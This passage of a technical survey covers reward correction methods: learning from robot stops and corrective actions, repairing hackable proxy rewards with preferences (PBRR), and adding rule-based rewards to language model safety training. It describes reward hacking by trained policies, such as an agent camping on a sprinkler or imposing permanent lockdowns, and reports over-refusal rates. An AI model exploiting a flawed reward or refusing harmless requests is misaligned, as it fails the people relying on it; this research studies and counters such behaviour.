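The bottle experiment suggests that a policy that rarely needs takeovers can still do the task badly. For each method, Chen and colleagues tested a policy that had needed takeovers at most 10% of the time. The expert's average reward over a run was −116, MEReQ's was −141, and the others ranged from −158 to −231.

Pronovost and colleagues study this problem with a simple intervention, a button that stops the robot. The correction is −1 for a step that triggers a stop and 0 for every other step. In Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently, they simulated a supervisor who pressed the button whenever the craft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, an earlier method that trains on this correction alone, learned to avoid every stop by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

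Their own method, RIFT, uses residual Q-learning to add the same correction to the old policy, and it learned to land. They prove that if some policy can avoid stops altogether, then as the weight on the old policy shrinks towards zero, the stops rule out certain actions and log π0 becomes the reward for choosing among the rest. In RLIF that reward is zero, so hovering is as good as landing.

The next table shows how often each method completed the task in simulation when the supervisor was unreliable.

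| Supervisor | Stops alone (RLIF) | Stops and old policy (RIFT) |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops 90% of good runs | 67% | 91% |
| Wrongly stops 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

RIFT's results depend on the old policy. When Pronovost and colleagues gave it an old policy that was trained only on the stop signal and succeeded about half the time, fine-tuning did not improve it. Their supervisors were all programs, so the robustness in the table still has to be confirmed with people, whose delays and mistakes are probably less regular.

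When a stop ends the robot's run, the learner has to value the state after the stop as if the run had continued. If it treats the stop as the end of the task, it leaves out all later reward. This mistake alone taught the policy to avoid stops above all else, even with the correction set to zero, and its success rate collapsed.

### Corrective actions and a known proxy

If r0 is available as a function, an intervention can supplement it directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) show a labeller short segments of past behaviour. The labeller may pick a step and name a better action. The labeller therefore doesn't have to watch continuously, and labels at most 1% of steps.

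The ICoPro algorithm learns a Q-function, an estimate of the total proxy reward after each action, without forming a correction g. It penalises the Q-function unless the labeller's action scores higher than every alternative by a fixed margin. Ordinary training on the proxy then spreads the effect to earlier states. To limit the number of labels, ICoPro also applies the margin in unlabelled states, to actions that a recent copy of the network prefers.

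In the Atari game Boxing, training on the proxy alone scored 2 points, and learning from the corrective actions alone scored 25. ICoPro scored 62, close to the scripted labeller's 66. However, that labeller had learned from the same rewards that serve as the proxy. The Atari results therefore show that corrective actions speed up learning from a reward, but they provide little evidence that these actions can correct a reward that is wrong.

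Highway driving is a better test, because there the labeller was trained on a different reward from the proxies. ICoPro came close to the labeller's driving with proxies of varying quality, while results with the proxy alone were unstable. In a small user study, people gave 500 corrective actions, and the proxy only penalised crashes. The car learned to overtake at high speed and crashed in 22% of runs, compared with 41% for a policy that imitated the same labels. Jiang and colleagues also replaced some of the scripted labeller's actions with random ones. Performance held up when fewer than a quarter of the actions were random, and when half were, ICoPro still did much better than the labeller it learned from.

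A learned g describes the task, so an engineer can inspect it or use it to train another robot. Putting the advice into the Q-function, as ICoPro does, loses this advantage. The values in ICoPro are a compromise between the proxy's totals and the margins, and may not be the totals of any reward.

### Forbidden actions and missing features

Demonstrations can also reveal a correction when r0 is known. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2020) assumes that the demonstrators pursue the known reward but obey a rule the robot doesn't know. The correction is then zero for permitted behaviour and minus infinity for forbidden behaviour.

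Suppose 20 couriers all take the dry 12 m path. Under the proxy alone, each had only a 12% chance of doing so. Forbidding the wet floor raises that chance to 100%, so the demonstrations are strong evidence for that rule. Nobody took a third path of 20 m either, but its chance under the proxy was only 0.004%, so its absence is almost no evidence that it is forbidden. The method therefore looks for behaviour that the proxy rewards but people avoid. At each step, it adds the rule that forbids the most probable behaviour without forbidding any demonstration, and it stops when further rules make little difference. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik et al., 2021) replaced the list of candidate rules with a neural network so that the method could handle continuous movements, and transferred the learned constraints to simulated robots with different bodies.

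A correction that can only subtract reward can't help where the proxy reward is too low, as it is in GPT-5's Walker-walk formula at speeds above the target. A strict prohibition is also brittle, because a single courier crossing the wet floor for a good reason eliminates the rule, whereas a finite penalty would remain consistent with that crossing.

Every method that adjusts feature weights fails when the relevant feature is missing from the robot's feature set. If a person keeps pushing a robot arm away from a laptop and the robot has no measure of distance to laptops, no choice of weights can explain the pushes. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu et al., 2021), the robot detects this and asks for help. The person then guides the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong, directly above the laptop, to one where it is absent. The feature's value should fall along the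 path, so every pair of states provides a comparison, and a path of 50 states provides 1,225. A network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the person's pushes then determine its weight in the reward.

### Interventions compared with preferences

An intervention happens at a particular moment, so the fault probably lies in the few steps before it, whereas a preference between two 50-step clips doesn't show which of the 100 steps made the difference. A takeover also resembles a preference for the person's continuation over the policy's from the same state, so the earlier steps cancel out of the comparison.

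Preferences are better than interventions at detecting small flaws. A person can compare two acceptable clips and pick the smoother one, but is unlikely to take the wheel over a slightly rough gear change. Similarly, Pronovost and colleagues' standard scripted supervisor stops the robot only when an action is worse than the best one by more than a fixed amount, so a smaller flaw never causes a stop, however often it occurs.

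Preferences also give better information about trade-offs than interventions do. Well-chosen pairs showed that the wet-floor penalty lies between 4 and 6 points. A supervisor who stops the robot on a wet path that saves 2 m, but lets it continue on one that saves 6 m, is making the same judgement, but the learner's data contain only one stop and one uneventful crossing. Unless the learner also accounts for the alternative routes, it will assign a larger penalty to some wet floors than to others.

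The label counts for interventions and preferences can't be compared directly, because the intervention count leaves out the time spent watching. The 654 steps in the highway trial amount to about 16 full runs of driving. When takeovers fill 5% of the time, a person watches 20 steps for each one that produces a label, and more as the policy improves. A preference requires watching two clips throughout training, so interventions take the least attention per label early on, while the policy still makes obvious mistakes.

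## What if optimizing the proxy leads to reward hacking?

In the robot-arm experiments, even an incomplete proxy brought the hand to the object, so the clips soon contained behavior worth comparing. A hackable proxy leads the policy away from the task, and nearly all of the policy's runs then exploit the same flaw. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) for this case. PBRR also learns an additive correction from preferences, but each comparison pairs a run of the current policy with a run of a reference policy, which is known and acceptable but need not be good.

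### Why two hacking runs teach little

In the tomato-watering task, the agent has 100 steps to visit nine tomato squares, and the true reward counts only the first visit to each. The proxy adds a misplaced reward for standing on the sprinkler.

A policy trained on the proxy goes to the sprinkler and stays there. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for watering a tomato and 0.2 points for each step on the sprinkler, without discounting. Two runs each spend 85 steps on the sprinkler, earning 17 points. One waters three tomatoes on the way and the other waters two, so their proxy totals are 20 and 19. A person also prefers the first run. A correction of s points per step on the sprinkler adds 85s to both totals and cancels when they are compared, so the person's preference provides no information about the sprinkler reward, which is the only number that is wrong.

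Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this happen when they applied Cao and colleagues' method to the task. Three tomatoes lie on the way to the sprinkler, and the runs differed in how many of them they watered, so the correction raised the reward on those three squares. The next policy got even more reward for staying in that part of the grid, never reached the tomatoes in the upper half, and produced another batch of similar runs.

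The rule for choosing pairs may make this worse. The method has a person compare the pairs on which an ensemble of correction networks disagrees most. Suppose the candidates include a reference run that waters five tomatoes and avoids the sprinkler. The hacking run scores 20 points under the proxy, a lead of 15 over the reference run. Three networks that change this lead by −1, 0 and +1 all predict with more than 99.999% confidence that a person will choose the hacking run. For a pair that is tied under the proxy, the same networks predict 27%, 50% and 73%. The rule therefore picks the tied pair instead of the pair where the proxy is badly wrong.

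PBRR doesn't need to search for such pairs. Suppose an agent chooses once among n actions, and the proxy overrates one of them so much that it ranks first. Only a comparison involving that action can expose the error. A random pair includes it with probability 2/n, so it takes n/2 random comparisons on average to find it, or 50 with 100 actions. A policy trained on the proxy always picks the overrated action, so a single comparison with a better reference action exposes the error.

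### The repair loop and its loss

PBRR repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on r0 + g, with g at zero in the first round.
2. Let this policy and the reference policy each perform k runs.
3. Collect a preference for each of the k² pairs that contain one run from each policy.
4. Refit g to all the preferences collected so far.

If the corrected reward still has a loophole, the next policy will probably exploit it, and the next comparisons will then penalize that behaviour. Somebody has to run the policy that exploits the loophole, so the method needs a simulator or a setting where bad behaviour does little harm.

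The loss for fitting g has three parts:

L = Lpref + λ₁ · mean over D⁺ of [G(A)² + G(B)²] + λ₂ · mean over D⁻ of G(W)².

Lpref is the usual cross-entropy loss on the corrected reward. A and B are the two runs in a pair, W is the run the person preferred, and G is the correction g totaled over a run. D⁺ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranked the same way as the person, and D⁻ contains the rest. The second term keeps g near zero where the proxy was already right. The third term applies to misranked pairs and keeps g near zero on the better run, so training has to fix the ranking by lowering the reward of the worse run.

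Take the hacking run from before, H, with a proxy total of 20 and a true total of 3. The reference run, T, waters five tomatoes and gets 5 points under both rewards. Its true lead is 2 points, so under the Bradley-Terry model 88% of people prefer it. Its lead under the proxy is −15, so the correction has to satisfy

G(T) − G(H) = 17.

The table shows three ways to do this. The last column shows a run that waters all nine tomatoes, assuming for simplicity that g doesn't affect it.

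| Correction | G(H) | G(T) | Corrected H | Corrected T | All nine tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the better run | 0 | +17 | 20 | 22 | 9 |
| Split the difference | −8.5 | +8.5 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 9 |
| Lower the worse run | −17 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

All three predict the same preferences between H and T, but only the last makes watering all nine tomatoes the best behaviour. An ordinary squared penalty on both totals would divide the correction equally between them, and the next policy would copy the reference policy.

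Noisy labels weaken this effect. If 12 of 100 people prefer H, their labels agree with the proxy and go into D⁺, where the loss pulls G(H) towards zero. PBRR sets λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of pairs in D⁺. With these weights, the best fit is about −10.6 for H and +5.3 for T, which puts both above the run with nine tomatoes. Collecting more labels for the same two runs wouldn't change the order of T and the best run, because the penalties always favour the same ratio between the two corrections. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied the noise in this task, raising the temperature of the simulated choices by 10% had no effect, but doubling it made PBRR worse. At the doubled temperature, a pair otherwise ranked correctly 90% of the time is ranked correctly only 75% of the time.

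### Staying close to the reference policy instead

A reference policy can also limit reward hacking without any labels. The designer trains on the proxy but subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy:

maximise J0(π) − β · F(π, πref).

J0 is the expected total proxy reward, F measures how different the two policies are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Language model developers usually compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan compare how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, called the occupancy measure. The two comparisons can differ because small changes in actions can lead to very different states, as when a slight change in steering at every step takes a car off the road.

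Their guarantee requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward in the situations the reference policy visits. Let ρ be that correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ.

χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which sums (μ − μref)²/μref over all states and actions, where μ and μref are the shares of time the new policy and the reference policy spend in each state-action pair. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and a new policy gains 0.5 on the proxy. If χ² is 0.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.25. If χ² is 1, the bound is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the same work, explains that a designer can maximise the right-hand side without access to the true reward.

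On several reward-hacking benchmarks, penalties on the occupancy measure led to better true performance than penalties on action probabilities. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive to the choice of β than the KL version.

However, the chi-squared divergence is infinite if the new policy does anything the reference policy never does. If the reference agent never visits the upper half of the tomato grid, a policy under this constraint can't water the tomatoes there. Loosening the constraint lets the policy reach those tomatoes, but also the sprinkler. *Correlated Proxies* used reasonably good reference policies, for which this limitation matters less.

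### Four tasks with hackable proxies

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took their environments from earlier work on reward hacking and mostly used weak reference policies.

| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Reference policy | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdown rules | Omits the political cost, so restrictions stay high when infections are low | Imitates a mixture of real governments' strategies | 6,241 |
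| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | Imitates a few demonstrations by a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Highway merging | Rewards mean velocity, so the cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few demonstrations by a model of human driving | 361 |
| Tomato watering | Rewards standing on the sprinkler | Learned to water a small subset of the tomatoes | 361 |

The method produces many preferences because it compares every run of one policy with every run of the other. The 6,241 pandemic preferences come from 79 runs of each policy. Answering them one by one would take a person 17 hours at ten seconds each, but ranking the 158 runs would provide the same information, so the counts overstate the work involved.

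A scripted teacher supplied all the labels and discounted each step by 1% relative to the one before. Clips in the insulin task are 1,920 steps long. Even if the discount restarts with each clip, the first 458 steps carry 99% of the weight, so the last three quarters of what a person would watch barely affect the labels.

### Results against other methods

The published results are curves, scaled so that the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. PBRR ended above the reference policy in all four tasks and matched or beat every other method. After two rounds, it was well ahead in every task except the highway task, where learning from scratch did equally well. Two rounds amount to 722 preferences for the highway and tomato tasks, 3,042 for the insulin task and 12,482 for the pandemic task.

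Learning from scratch failed on the tomato task. After about 1,800 preferences, the learned reward gave the agent credit each time it entered a tomato square, and the agent stayed on one square for the whole run. The labels had consistently favoured runs that visited more tomato squares, but those labels fit this reward as well as the true one. The proxy already counts only first visits, so a correction doesn't have to learn to ignore repeat visits.

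The other methods' performance also went up and down in three of the tasks, and sometimes fell as preferences accumulated. A designer without the true reward couldn't tell which round had produced the good policy.

Constraining the policy to the reference policy did worse than PBRR in every task, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to choose the constraint's divergence measure and strength. In the highway task, the strength they chose was the largest they tried for that measure, so a stronger constraint might have done better. Combining a constraint with a learned correction didn't match PBRR either, even when each round's policy became the reference for the next.

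The original comparison used three random seeds. The researchers later ran six more for each method, though with fewer rounds in every task except the tomato task, and averaged the middle five of the nine results. No method was significantly better than PBRR in any round after the first preferences were collected. PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round of each task except the highway task. This is a lenient criterion when there are many rounds, but PBRR's average also matched or exceeded every other method's in every round from the second onwards.

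The preference counts exclude the preferences used for tuning. To choose the learning rate and network size, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used preferences that included runs of a policy trained on the true reward. They tuned the method that learns from scratch in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a designer facing a new task would have no such policy.

### Which parts of the method matter

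PBRR chooses comparisons differently from Cao and colleagues' method and uses a different loss, and it needs both changes. When the ordinary preference loss replaced PBRR's loss, performance was lower and less stable in all four tasks, because the correction raised the reward for the reference policy's mediocre actions. PBRR also needed more preferences in every task except the highway one when it kept its own loss but chose pairs the old way.

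In the highway and tomato tasks, either penalty was enough on its own. Removing the penalty on correctly ranked pairs did the most harm in the pandemic task, while in the insulin task the most harm came from removing the penalty on the better run of a misranked pair.

Another test replaced half of the comparisons with pairs in which both runs came from the current policy. This slowed early progress in the tomato and pandemic tasks and made the insulin policy worse in later rounds. In the pandemic task, however, the mixture eventually overtook PBRR. Once the worst exploits are gone, comparing two runs of a fairly good policy may reveal smaller differences that comparisons with a poor reference policy can't.

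PBRR worked about as well when the reference policy was an untrained network that acted at random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that a reference policy has to reach situations that the hacking policy doesn't, and that its performance matters little. But a random run can expose a hack only if people sometimes prefer it to the hacking run. This is plausible when the hack blocks an on-ramp or imposes a permanent lockdown. It would be less likely when the hacking policy does most of the task well and cheats on one part, because people would prefer the hacking run in almost every comparison.

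PBRR's loss favours lowering rewards, so it should suit proxies that are never below the true reward, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call overly optimistic. The insulin proxy is sometimes too low, because it penalises treatments that keep the patient healthy but cost money. In another test, the tomato proxy gave negative reward for three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR still came close to the best possible result, but used more preferences. In the highway task, it took one round to repair a proxy that had no reward for speed.

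A fourth test isn't evidence on this question because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mislabel its proxy as pessimistic. The proxy cuts the pandemic reward's penalty for critical cases to a twentieth, which can only raise the reward, so it is overly optimistic by their own definition.

PBRR failed in the tomato environment when the proxy was a randomly initialised neural network. Such a network returns the same arbitrary reward each time the agent visits a given square, so it consistently favours some useless behaviour, which random numbers drawn afresh at each step would not do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend learning from scratch if the designer can't supply an informative proxy.

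### Why the older method works on robot arms

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that Cao and colleagues' method succeeded on robot arms because the proxies there led to real progress on the task. This explanation fits most of the evidence, including the result with the proxy that only brought the hand to the object. But it doesn't explain why the method also succeeded with the negated proxy.

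The training schedule may also matter. Cao and colleagues collect new preferences every 5,000 steps, while the policy is still changing, so the stored clips show many kinds of behaviour. On the tomato task, the benchmark version trains a policy for 100,000 steps before each batch of comparisons, and by then the policy has settled at the sprinkler. The benchmark version also uses PPO, whereas Cao and colleagues use an algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly.

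A third difference is the scale of the rewards. The benchmark version keeps the bound on the correction, so the correction may be too small to cancel a large reward for hacking. Testing the old method with a looser bound and more frequent comparisons would show how much of its failure comes from the choice of pairs.

Sometimes a hackable proxy does no harm even without a correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started every policy as a copy of the reference policy in three of their tasks. In the tomato task, they had to start from random weights, because training on the proxy from the reference policy didn't lead to reward hacking.

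### What the theorems cover

The first theorem bounds regret, which is how much less true return the two compared policies earn than the best policy, averaged over the pair and summed over all rounds. It assumes that a run's true return is a weighted sum of known features and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, so the bound on the average loss per round shrinks about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. An earlier method without a proxy has the same bound, up to constants, so the theorem doesn't show that the proxy reduces the number of preference labels needed.

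The theorem is also about a different algorithm from the one in the benchmarks. That algorithm keeps a list of policies that could still be the best, given the preferences so far. It compares the current policy with the reference policy only while both are on the list and the pair is nearly as informative as the most informative pair. Otherwise it switches to the most informative pair. The theorem depends on this rule because always using a reference policy that is worse than the best one would add the same loss in every round, and regret would grow in proportion to T. The list is impractical to compute for neural-network rewards, so the benchmark version always uses the reference policy.

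Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the variant on three randomly generated problems with six states, three actions and four steps per run. In the second half of the 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T, as the theorem predicts. But they had to make the margin of uncertainty much smaller than the theorem requires, because with the full margin the algorithm would not have ruled out any policies in a feasible number of rounds.

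The second theorem does apply to the benchmark version's choice of pairs. It states that, as the number of rounds goes to infinity, the best policy for the corrected reward performs at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. It requires four things:

- People always prefer the run with the lower regret, here meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones, and never make a mistake.
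- The fit uses the same model of preferences.
- The comparisons include every run that either policy could produce.
- The two penalties on g fade away.

The experiments meet only the last condition, since their labels are noisy and depend on total reward. The third condition is the least realistic, because a random policy on the tomato grid chooses among four moves at each of 100 steps, which gives about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. The theorem also concerns the best policy for the corrected reward, and training may not find that policy.

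A policy that beats the reference policy may still be far from the best. Suppose that, after one repair, the agent switches to an action that is better than the reference action, but a third action, which the proxy underrates, is better still. People now prefer the agent's runs, and the corrected reward also ranks those runs higher, so the loss penalizes any further change and the agent never tries the third action. The variant with the extra exploration rule is meant to escape such cases.

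### Training longer on the corrected reward

A corrected reward should also work for policies other than the ones that helped produce it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies from different random starting points on the final corrected rewards. In the highway, insulin and pandemic tasks, these policies came close to the best possible performance. Training for longer than in the repair rounds improved the pandemic policy further and did not worsen the highway policy.

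In the insulin task, however, performance eventually got worse. Each repair round had trained the policy for 1.5 million steps, about 260 full runs of the simulated patient. When trained for many more steps, the new policy apparently reached behaviour that no comparison had covered and that the corrected reward overrates, an error that the shorter training had hidden.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new policies for as many steps as the repair rounds used. This works only if the new policies learn about as fast as those in the repair rounds, but a better algorithm could reach the same behaviour in fewer steps. Training for longer during the repair is more reliable, because people can then compare the resulting runs with the reference policy and the next fit can correct the error.

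## How are rules added to learned reward models in language model safety training?

In the robot and control tasks, the proxy was usually a short formula and the correction a neural network. Language model developers reverse this. Their proxy is a reward model, a large network trained on people's choices between answers, and their correction is a small weighted sum over explicit rules. They use a learned proxy because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but they can write rules for some behavior, such as how an assistant should refuse to help with a crime.

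The method comes from Rule Based Rewards, which Mu and colleagues developed at OpenAI. They trained their reward model on comparisons that people judged only for helpfulness, and none of the prompts asked for anything unsafe. As a result, when a request called for a refusal, the model's scores didn't separate good refusals from rude ones or from answers with forbidden content, such as working malware.

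### From a written policy to features

The rules are based on a two-part policy. The first part sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The second part assigns one of three responses to each category. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. A soft refusal, for users who may harm themselves, also acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help. The third response is to comply, which the assistant should do for everything else, including harmless requests that look dangerous, such as classifying a hateful text.

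Mu and colleagues broke the policy into 21 propositions, or yes-or-no statements about an answer. Another language model, the grader, reads a description of the policy, a few examples and the answer, and outputs yes or no. The feature is the probability of "yes", which also reflects how certain the grader is. Mu and colleagues found that language models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy.

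The propositions also place each answer in one of five tiers: ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing forbidden content. In a hard refusal, mentioning a safety policy is a flaw in style, but judging the user is unacceptable. A tier's probability is the product of the probabilities of the propositions that define it, rescaled so that the five add up to 1. These probabilities are also features, and they matter because a plain weighted sum gives partial credit. An answer that apologises, refuses and then supplies the malware would still earn points for the apology, but its probability of being ideal is close to zero.

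Together this gives 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests the assistant should fulfil.

### Fitting the weights

The corrected reward for an answer is

r0 + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where the φ are the features and the w are the weights. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. The rules determine the ranking, so nobody has to compare the answers. For each pair, the loss is

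max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)),

where R is the corrected reward. The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. The Bradley-Terry loss would be a poor choice here, because rankings produced by rules are as consistent as a unanimous vote, and the weights could grow without limit.

Suppose a user asks for malware, and the corrected reward has three features with small initial weights.

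| | Weight | Refusal | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score r0 | | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Contains an apology | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| States that it can't help | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Contains forbidden content | −0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Corrected reward | | 1.95 | 2.55 |

The rules score the refusal 1.4 points higher than the malware, but the base model scores the malware 2 points higher, so the malware still has the higher total, 2.55 against 1.95. The loss is 1 + 2.55 − 1.95 = 1.6. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the two answers on that weight's feature. When the weights reach 1.05, 1.11 and −1.05, the refusal leads by exactly one point and training stops changing them. Because the loss includes the base model's score, r0, this is a joint fit, and a new reward model with a different scale needs new weights.

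Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, from +1 for the ideal tier to −1 for forbidden content. After training with these weights, 2.9% of refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying the weights by ten raised this to 67.5%, and fitted weights gave 76.7%. Models trained with hand-set weights generally refused more harmless requests than those trained with fitted weights.

People labelled only 518 answers in the whole procedure, and Mu and colleagues used those labels to improve the grader's instructions, not to fit the weights. The labelling took more work than that number suggests, because researchers judged every proposition for each answer. That comes to more than 7,000 yes-or-no judgements, even if they skipped propositions that don't apply to that type of response. They also had to write the policy. The weights are fitted to rankings that the rules produce, so fitting them can't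 show that a rule is wrong.

The largest grader agreed with the researchers' labels 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%, which is worse than guessing. These figures are somewhat inflated because they include answers used to tune the instructions. The largest grader was least accurate, at 82.9%, on whether an answer fulfils the request completely, which is probably the question that requires the most judgment.

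### Fewer unsafe answers without more refusals

Mu and colleagues compared three language models. The first was trained only on the helpfulness reward. The second used a reward model that had also learned from more than 20,000 human ratings of answers to the safety prompts. The third used the helpfulness reward plus rules. Researchers on the team then checked the answers without seeing which model had written each one. The last column comes from a separate test on 790 unsafe requests from real users, scored by Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta.

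| Training reward | Unsafe answers | Over-refusals | F1 | Unsafe answers to real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 95.8 | 14.3% |
| With human safety ratings | 0.0% | 15.3% | 91.7 | 1.2% |
| With rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 97.1 | 4.8% |

An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of answers that aren't unsafe, a, and the share of harmless requests the model doesn't refuse, b:

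F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

For the model with human ratings, a is 100% and b is 84.7%, so their harmonic mean is 91.7%. This mean is closer to the lower of two unequal numbers, so a model can't get a high score by refusing everything.

The 5.4-point lead over human ratings is well outside the margin of error, but the 1.3-point lead over the helpfulness-only model is not, since the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8. The last column is stronger evidence against the helpfulness-only model, which gives three times as many unsafe answers as the model with rules. F1 weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally, but a developer who thinks that one set of instructions for a weapon is worse than five needless refusals might choose the model with human ratings.

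The first version of that model refused every harmless request in the test. Mu and colleagues traced this to the ratings, because annotators had included a refusal and marked it down for only a third of the harmless prompts. The researchers replaced answers by hand with refusals from a list of about 50 and trained the model again. Rules avoid this problem because they penalise a needless refusal whenever one occurs in training. They also avoid some of the annotators' errors of judgement. In one experiment, annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no help to users elsewhere.

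### What the ablations show

The ablations used a smaller language model and an automatic version of the test, which relies on the same propositions as the training reward. On this test, the model with rules scored an F1 of 94.1. When Mu and colleagues limited the human safety data to 518 answers, F1 was 81.5. The comparison is rough because the annotators were not the researchers who labelled the answers for the rules, but it suggests that a small number of labels is more useful for checking a grader than for training a reward model.

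Adding the rules also improved reward models with the opposite problem, refusing too often. F1 rose from 85.7 to 93.9 for the reward model trained on human ratings, and from 87.7 to 94.2 for one trained on outdated safety data. However, 93.8% of refusals were in the ideal style with human ratings, compared with 76.7% with the rules.

Some of the improvement comes from training before reinforcement learning, when the model learned to imitate the ideal answers from the synthetic data. Imitation without the rule reward gave an F1 of 92.3, up from 89.9 for helpfulness-only training, but none of the refusals had the ideal style.

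Dropping the base score on the safety prompts, so that only the rules counted there, gave 92.7, which is hardly different from 94.1 given standard errors of almost a point. The correction is nearly the whole reward on these prompts, and the base model matters mostly for other prompts.

Smaller graders made the language model refuse more often, while safety stayed about the same. The ranking errors may explain why. With the smallest grader, the fitted reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 5% of comparisons for hard refusals but 33% for harmless requests. With the largest grader, both rates were below 2%. An error rate of only 5% on hard refusals is surprising for a grader with 43.8% accuracy. One possible explanation is that the weights apply to the grader's probabilities rather than its yes-or-no answers. A grader that always outputs "no" is useless as a classifier, but it may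 still give "yes" a higher probability for answers where "yes" is right.

The fit itself needs little data. About 300 prompts per type of response, with four answers each, gave a low ranking error.

### Sparrow's rule model

DeepMind combined rules with a preference model two years earlier. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a dialogue agent with rules written in everyday language. Raters judged separately whether answers broke each rule, and DeepMind trained a second reward model on those judgements to predict violations. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind added this model's normalised output to the preference score. When people tried to make Sparrow break its rules, they succeeded 8% of the time.

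Sparrow's rule model learned what each rule means from more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations, and it was weaker on rules with little data. The main difference in Rule Based Rewards is that OpenAI's grader is given each rule in its instructions, so a developer can change a rule by editing text.

As a second difference, Mu and colleagues point out that Sparrow's developers didn't fit the sum to rank answers correctly. Normalising puts the two scores on a similar scale, but a serious violation may still lower the total by less than the answer's helpfulness raises it.

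### Rules that language models select or write

In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of safety rules. They had GPT-4 write 400 rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair of answers, a classifier picks five rules that suit the topic and on which the answers differ most. The answer with the higher average score on those five is labeled as preferred. A new reward model is trained on these labels, so it learns the rules during training instead of having them added to its output afterward. In January 2025, this model had the highest safety score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

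According to a theorem in the same work, choosing the rules with the largest differences gives the most information about the true preference. But all five rules count equally, so if the differences are equally large, an answer that contains forbidden content but does better on four points of style wins four to one. In Rule Based Rewards, a large weight on forbidden content would prevent this.

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, keep the reward model and add rules to it, but a language model writes the rules. DeepSeek-R1 reads 256 pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one, and explains why it is better. It extracts rules from its own reasoning and merges duplicates, which leaves 1–2% of the original list. A small model checks each new answer against the rules, and the corrected reward is

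r0 + 10 · (share of rules satisfied) − 7.5,

minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The 7.5 has no effect on training, because their algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of all answers to the same prompt. The factor of 10 is crucial. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and with two answers per prompt, as here, only their order remains. The rules therefore change training only when they reverse the order of the base scores. If there were 20 rules, satisfying one more would be worth half a point with the factor and a twentieth of a point without it.

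The results fit this account. The model trained with the corrected reward won 77.2% of test-set comparisons against the starting model, and the one trained with the reward model alone won 75.9%. Two variants without the factor won 75.7% and 74.6%, so unscaled rules didn't help. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with GPT-4's and adjusts for length, was 21.6% with rules, 15.1% with the reward model alone and 16.8% with the best alternative.

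Wang and Xiong also told the checker to accept a rule only if the answer was concise, which probably explains some of the gain on a length-adjusted measure. The rules come from the same preference data as the reward model but are fitted separately. They are a second estimate of the whole reward rather than a description of where the reward model is wrong.

### Rubrics that replace the reward model

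Much of the work in 2026 drops the base reward model, r0, and uses only rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, such as "mentions that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy", each worth a number of points. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as the weighted sum of the scores on all criteria, which is the Rule Based Rewards formula without r0.

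*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind, with 402 prompts and about seven criteria per prompt. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. On 81 held-out prompts, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30.

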